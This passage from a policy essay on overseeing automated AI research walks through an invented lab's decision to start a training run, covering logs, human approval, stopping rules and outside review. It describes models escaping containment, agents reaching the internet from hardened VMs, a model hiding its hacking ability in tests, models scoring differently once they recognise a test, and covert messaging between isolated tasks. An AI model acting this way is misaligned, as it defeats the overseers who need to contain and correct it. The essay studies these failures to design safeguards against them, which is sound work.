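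A wait of 14 days is long enough for some checks but not for the most thorough ones. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, and other reviews have taken much longer:

| Check | Time it took | Possible in 14 days? | Possible in 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's measurement of one time horizon | At least 7–14 days | Just | Yes |
| OpenAI's decision on whether Astra was Critical | Up to 25 days | No | Yes |
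| SecureBio's pilot review of Anthropic's report | About 2 months | No | Yes |
| METR's assessment of AI acceleration at Anthropic | 11 weeks | No | Yes |

Even a check that fits into 14 days leaves little time to fix any problems it finds. Gangwar reports no reason for choosing 14 days, or for choosing 60 to 90 in law. Anthropic could base the number on how long its required checks take when run in parallel, plus time for repairs. Given the times above, 14 days would be too short for a serious review, while 90 would be enough for any of these four.

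The wait will probably slow progress only slightly, because older models can keep working in the meantime. Suppose a company starts using a better research model every 60 days and can't begin work on the next one until the current one is in use. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days, or by 23 percent, and a 90-day wait would make it two and a half times as long. But research can continue during the wait. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers made up for about 85 percent of the drop by using other models more.

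The rule also needs to define what work it covers and what counts as a new model. Fixing a training cluster helps both safety research and the next model, and a company could improve an existing model in small steps without ever calling it new. Lorica raises the related question of what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. One answer would be to start a new wait whenever a model's score on a fixed set of research tasks rose by an agreed amount. As with any fixed-length pause, the company should also have to pass its checks before using the model.

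### Logging decisions and reserving some for people

OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. That would help legislators see how fast research was changing, but a yearly or quarterly total wouldn't show who made a particular decision. For that, a company would need a log of important changes to its models and training systems. Each entry would record which person or agent made the change, on whose instruction, and why. The agents should not be able to edit the log.

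People could read only a small part of such a log. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a week and a reviewer reads 100 of them at random. If agents wrongly weakened a safeguard in 300 of the changes, the reviewer would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If they did so in five, the chance would be only about 5 percent. Random checks can catch a frequent mistake, but they will usually miss a rare one, even if it is serious. AI systems could read the rest, though a system based on the same model as the agents might overlook the same mistakes.

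Some decisions should require a person's approval in advance. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. This is current practice, which the company could change as agents improve. A binding rule would name the decisions that need approval, which could include starting a frontier training run, changing what it rewards, connecting the model to the internet, weakening its monitoring, and letting a new model work on its successor.

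The list of decisions that need human approval has to be short. Someone who must review 200 requests in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably start approving them without reading them. For each decision on the list, the computer system should block the change until two named people have approved it, because a written policy alone might not stop an AI agent that has the system access to make it.

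Reserving decisions for people slows research, because work stops while they sleep or disagree, and a rival without the rule would move faster. But it keeps somebody responsible and, unlike a fixed wait, delays only the decisions that matter most. The two methods work well together because a fixed wait gives the people who approve a new model for research time to collect evidence about it.

### Where the historical cases stop being a guide

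People did the work in all the historical cases, and several checks depended on this. The biologists of 1974 had little reason to break their moratorium secretly, because they did experiments to publish them. An AI agent has no career to protect and doesn't need a publication. He Jiankui's experiment required doctors, patients and advisers, so several people knew about it before the twins were born, though they didn't stop it. After the loss of *Challenger*, investigators could ask Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald what their managers had said. If agents make a decision among themselves, there may be no such witness, and investigators will have to rely on the logs.

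Agents' opinions are also less independent than those of a community of experts. Compton's poll of 150 scientists in Chicago found a wide range of opinions about using the atomic bomb. Polling 150 copies of one model would be more like asking the same scientist 150 times, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a training run is safe.

Other lessons don't depend on who does the research. A safety argument can still have a flaw, a reviewer paid by the company still has a conflict of interest, and the public still bears the risk. Elected representatives can therefore learn from the Cambridge citizens' board, but they would have to give a similar board a different task today. The Cambridge board heard evidence and deliberated for about four months. At the rate METR measured, the time horizons of the best models would more than double in that time, so a verdict on one particular model would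 soon be out of date. A new board should instead recommend what evidence a company needs before using any new model.

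## A worked example of deciding whether to start a training run

Larkfield is an invented frontier lab with 300 researchers, and its nearest rival is three months behind. It has finished pretraining a new model and wants to begin its largest reinforcement learning run in six weeks. Twelve people will decide whether to start it: the chief executive, the chief scientist, the heads of research, safety, security, products, policy, finance and law, two research leads, and the leader of the run. All twelve own shares in Larkfield.

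Larkfield's procedure combines rules that real companies had adopted by December 2026 with some stricter ones.

### Weeks 1 and 2: the estimate and the dissent

Three members of the safety team write the risk estimate. The leader of the run gives them the plan but can't edit their work. They use the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The estimate covers the run and six months of use inside the company.

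The argument forms part of a safety case, which applies only to a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Larkfield therefore lists the tasks, network settings and tools that the argument assumes. If someone later gives the model a new tool, the argument no longer covers the run.

The example estimates a 1 in 5 chance that the model makes a serious attempt to break out. If it does, it has an estimated 1 in 20 chance of getting past the containment. Staff would then have a 1 in 10 chance of failing to stop it in time, and such a failure would have a 1 in 10 chance of causing severe harm. Multiplying the four figures gives 1 in 10,000. The first figure is high because models at real labs broke out several times in 2026, and Axios reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

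In week 2 a researcher from another team writes a dissent report. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases include this step, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The dissenter looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to reply.

Larkfield's dissenter notices that the figures for containment and for stopping the model depend on the same test of its hacking ability. If the model hid its ability in that test, both figures would be wrong. Containment might then fail half the time, and staff might never stop the model in time. The same multiplication gives a risk of 1/5 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/10, or 1 percent, if the argument is flawed.

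Two of Larkfield's last 40 safety reports turned out to contain a mistake this serious, so the authors and the dissenter agree on a 5 percent chance of a flaw. The flawed-argument formula then gives the overall risk:

(0.95 × 1 in 10,000) + (0.05 × 1 in 100) ≈ 6 in 10,000

About five of those six come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The 5 percent is uncertain, because two mistakes in 40 reports are consistent with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 17 percent. The total could therefore range from about 2 to 18 in 10,000. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* cites a finding from other fields that one in ten articles in two elite journals had flawed statistical results, but this doesn't settle the rate, because many such errors don't change an article's conclusion.

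### Weeks 3 and 4: outside tests and stopping rules

Two outside evaluators already work inside Larkfield. An independent fund appoints and pays them. They can read the whole safety case and the company's internal messages, and talk to any employee.

Real evaluators have had less access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. When Apollo Research, one of the four, is contacted by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. But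 an employee with bad news may not want OpenAI to know about the conversation.

By the end of week 4, Larkfield's evaluators have checked the calculations and the containment design. They haven't checked whether the model hid its hacking ability, which would require new tests the model has never seen. These tests wouldn't be finished until six weeks after the proposed start. The evaluators think the tests would catch about half of all flaws of this kind.

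Meanwhile, the security team has an older model attack the containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a similar exercise, in which AI agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. Larkfield's model finds one route to the internet, and engineers close it.

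The head of safety also writes down what would stop the run. This is common in principle. The company policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares all set conditions for halting development when safeguards are too weak. Larkfield's conditions are more specific:

- The run stops automatically if the model reaches an outside network, or if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within 30 minutes.
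- The head of safety must stop it if the model breaks through a deliberately weakened copy of the security controls, which OpenAI calls a canary evaluation. The real controls might be next.
- The head of safety must also stop it if the model succeeds at more than 45 percent of the hacking tasks, because the safety case assumes less ability than that.
- Anyone who finds a new fact that undermines the safety case, such as a flaw in the containment software, can require a pause while the authors respond.

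None of these depends on the model's written reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Larkfield sets its restart test in the same week, before anyone knows what might go wrong. To restart a paused run, engineers must explain what caused the pause, the stop system must work in 30 surprise drills in a row, and the repair must withstand two weeks of attacks. A stop system that fails one time in ten would pass 20 drills in a row 12 percent of the time, but 30 in a row only 4 percent. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave safety drills a lower priority and favoured continuous attacks on its safeguards. Attacks are better at finding unknown weaknesses, but drills also test whether tired staff can use the stop system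 in the middle of the night.

### Week 5: an engineer objects

All 300 researchers can read the safety case. If one of them objects in writing, the objection goes unedited to the twelve deciders and the evaluators. An objector can speak at the meeting and delay it by up to five working days, but can't block the run. For a year afterwards, Larkfield can't dismiss the objector without first showing its reasons to an independent reviewer.

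An engineer who writes training tasks points out that the file names in the hacking test reveal that it is a test. The safety team changes the names and runs it again, and the model's success rate rises from 31 to 38 percent. The safety case still holds, but the margin below the 45 percent score that would stop the run has halved. In case the tasks contain other clues, the head of safety lowers that threshold to 42 percent.

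### Week 6: whether to wait six more weeks

The deciders can start on time with a risk of about 6 in 10,000, or wait six weeks for the new tests. If the tests find a flaw, which has about a 1 in 40 chance, Larkfield will have to rewrite the safety case. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2.5 percent, and the risk falls with it:

(0.975 × 1 in 10,000) + (0.025 × 1 in 100) ≈ 3.5 in 10,000

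Waiting would therefore lower the risk by about 2.5 in 10,000. The finance team expects the new model to add $3.5 billion a year to sales, so a six-week delay would cost about $400 million. Whether that is a good price depends largely on how bad the harm would be:

| If severe harm occurred, it would mean | Lives saved on average by waiting | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 deaths | 1.2 | $320 million |
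| Probably 5,000 deaths, with a 10% chance of 1 million | 26 | $15 million |
| 1 million deaths | 250 | $1.6 million |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths, but its framework also describes a new biological threat that could cause millions. American regulators commonly accept costs of somewhat more than $10 million for each life a safety rule saves. By that standard, waiting costs far too much in the first row and is well worth the money in the last.

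Larkfield's safety team considers the middle row the most realistic, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to wait in that case. Someone who would spend $20 million to save a life would wait, while someone who would spend only $10 million would start. Some people would pay extra to avoid a disaster that kills many people at once. Others would count the patients who might benefit from an earlier model. If having the model six weeks sooner saved more than 26 lives, waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented, but nobody at Larkfield can predict the benefits that precisely.

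It also matters who pays for waiting and who bears the risk. Most of the $400 million would come from Larkfield's shareholders, while most of the people at risk have never heard of the run. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If that is $100 billion and severe harm would bankrupt it, reducing the risk by 2.5 in 10,000 is worth only $25 million to them. They would lose money by waiting even in the last row, where the case for waiting is overwhelming.

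The head of research objects that the formula could forbid anything. Ord and colleagues anticipate this complaint, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is perfectly safe. They reply that their method would make a large difference even to someone who was 90 percent sure it was wrong. That is true of the tiny risks physicists calculate for colliders, but less so here. Someone who gave 90 percent weight to Larkfield's original estimate and 10 percent to the adjusted one would put the risk at 1.5 in 10,000, so the disagreement at Larkfield is real. *Big Bang, Low Bar* gives a better answer for AI. It defends the principle that a large enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely, and notes that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny.

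The head of products worries that waiting would cut Larkfield's lead over its rival from 13 weeks to seven. The rival might not slow down too. Suppose the rival's run would be as risky as Larkfield's, and Larkfield's delay made the rival 10 percentage points more likely to skip an outside review. That would add 0.25 in 10,000 to the total risk, a tenth of the amount by which waiting would reduce it. On these figures, competition would cancel the benefit of waiting only if the delay made the rival certain to skip a review that it would otherwise have done.

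Larkfield also can't justify a weaker safeguard by pointing to what the rival might do. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards after another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI must publicly say it is doing so, judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

Seven of the twelve want to start on time and five want to wait. The two groups understand the evidence about equally well but disagree about how much risk other people should bear for a benefit that goes partly to Larkfield.

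In this example, the legislature has settled that question. After hearing from a citizens' panel, it set a limit of 5 in 10,000 for the risk of severe harm from any training run, including the risk that the safety argument is wrong. Larkfield therefore has to wait. The limit is crude because it treats 5,000 deaths the same as a million and ignores the model's benefits. But elected representatives set it before anyone knew which company it would delay, and they can change it.

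A limit like this would be easy to evade if the company chose the inputs. If Larkfield lowered its estimate of the chance of a flaw from 5 to 4 percent, the total would fall to 4.96 in 10,000 and the run could start on time, even though it would be no safer. The law therefore leaves that estimate to the evaluators.

### Signing and publishing the decision

The new tests take six weeks and find no flaw. The people who wrote the estimate sign it, and the dissenter signs the dissent. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each sign the safety case, and any of them can veto the run. OpenAI's September guidelines gave people in similar posts the same power, according to 卜. These vetoes are useful but don't replace outside review, because all three people work for the chief executive. Nobody at Larkfield may sign for someone who refuses, as a manager did for Allan McDonald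 before the *Challenger* launch.

Larkfield's chief executive signs last and accepts the remaining risk in writing. Under the document, that acceptance lapses if the run continues for more than 12 weeks, if the model gets a new tool, or if its hacking score passes 42 percent. The idea of listing these conditions comes from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which requires OpenAI to record foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold.

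Outsiders have known about the run since week 3, when Larkfield published the planned start date, its definition of severe harm and the evaluators' names. Within a week of the final decision, it publishes the original estimate and the adjusted estimate with its range. It also publishes the dissent, the objection, the votes, and the evaluators' account of what they could and couldn't check. It withholds the containment details and the exact test questions, and the evaluators confirm that it has withheld nothing else that matters.

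On the 19th day of training, the monitors detect the model passing messages between two isolated tasks, and the head of safety stops the run. Larkfield announces the pause within 72 hours. According to CPO Magazine, an Illinois bill sets the same deadline for reporting critical safety failures and requires a yearly outside audit. By repeating parts of the training with one element changed, engineers trace the behaviour to a badly designed reward. Attackers get around the first repair after five days but can't break the second. The run resumes after 23 days.

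### The same run with one safeguard missing

Without the outside evaluators, the authors would choose the chance of a flaw themselves. They might honestly settle on 4 percent, which would put the total just under the limit. An observer would see a run that started on time, a confident report and a risk of 5 in 10,000. If Larkfield made 40 such decisions, about two would depend on a seriously flawed argument, compared with one under outside review. The chance of severe harm across all 40 runs would still be only about 2 percent, so a long record of safe runs would not show that the evaluators were unnecessary. A better warning sign would be a series of estimates that all fell just below the limit.

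Without protection for objectors, the engineer might say nothing about the file names. The hacking score would stay at 31 percent, and the run would start with a less cautious stopping rule. An observer could take the lack of objections for agreement. But if each of 300 researchers independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be 5 percent. If fear cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of silence would be 74 percent. An observer who had thought fear and openness equally likely should conclude from the silence that fear was about 15 times as likely. There is evidence that dismissals can cause such fear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that communications around their dismissal had made former colleagues at OpenAI afraid to speak and work as they used to.

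If Larkfield had no restart test, it might resume after three days with the first repair, which the attackers could have beaten. To an observer, a short pause and a statement that management was confident might even look more competent than a pause of 23 days. The warning sign would be an announcement of new safeguards with no mention of which fault they repaired. In August OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. That may well have been true, since OpenAI was also worried about Astra, but the statement made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the company had fixed what went wrong in July. At Larkfield, the clearest warning sign would be a second alert of the same kind a few weeks later.

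The absence of a public mandate would be the hardest failure to see. The estimate, dissent, review and objection would all be the same, but the seven-to-five vote would decide the matter and the run would start on time. Larkfield might publish its own limit, perhaps 10 in 10,000, and meet it easily. An observer would find the paperwork in order and might not notice that people who gained from the run had decided how much danger everyone else should accept. A limit that rises whenever a new model approaches it would be a sign of this failure. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, which would at least let outsiders see when a limit had changed.

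### The steps in one table

| Step | Responsible person | Evidence required | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: estimate the risk | Lead author on the safety team | Definition of harm, a probability for each step, and any shared assumptions | A rating such as "low" with no number |
| Week 2: attack the estimate | Researcher from another team | Written dissent with a separate estimate, and the authors' reply | Dissenters always reach the authors' number |
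| Weeks 3–12: review from outside | Independent evaluators | New tests, interviews and full access to the safety case | Evaluators rely only on the company's tests |
| Week 4: set stopping rules | Head of safety | Preset scores, automatic stops and tests of the containment | Someone loosens a rule as the model nears it |
| Week 4: set the restart test | Head of security | List of drills and attacks that a repair must survive | The company names a restart date before it knows the cause |
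| Week 5: hear objections | Chief executive | Unedited objections and written replies | Nobody objects |
| Week 6: compare the risk with the public limit | All twelve deciders | Total risk, including the chance of a flawed argument | The total is always just under the limit |
| Week 12: sign | Chief executive and three holders of a veto | Signed reasons, and conditions that end the approval | Someone signs for a colleague who refused |
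| Week 13: publish | Head of policy | Both estimates, the dissent, the votes and the evaluators' statement | Only the lower estimate appears |
| During the run: respond to alerts | Head of safety | Alert records, results of drills and a cause for each pause | The same fault returns after a restart |
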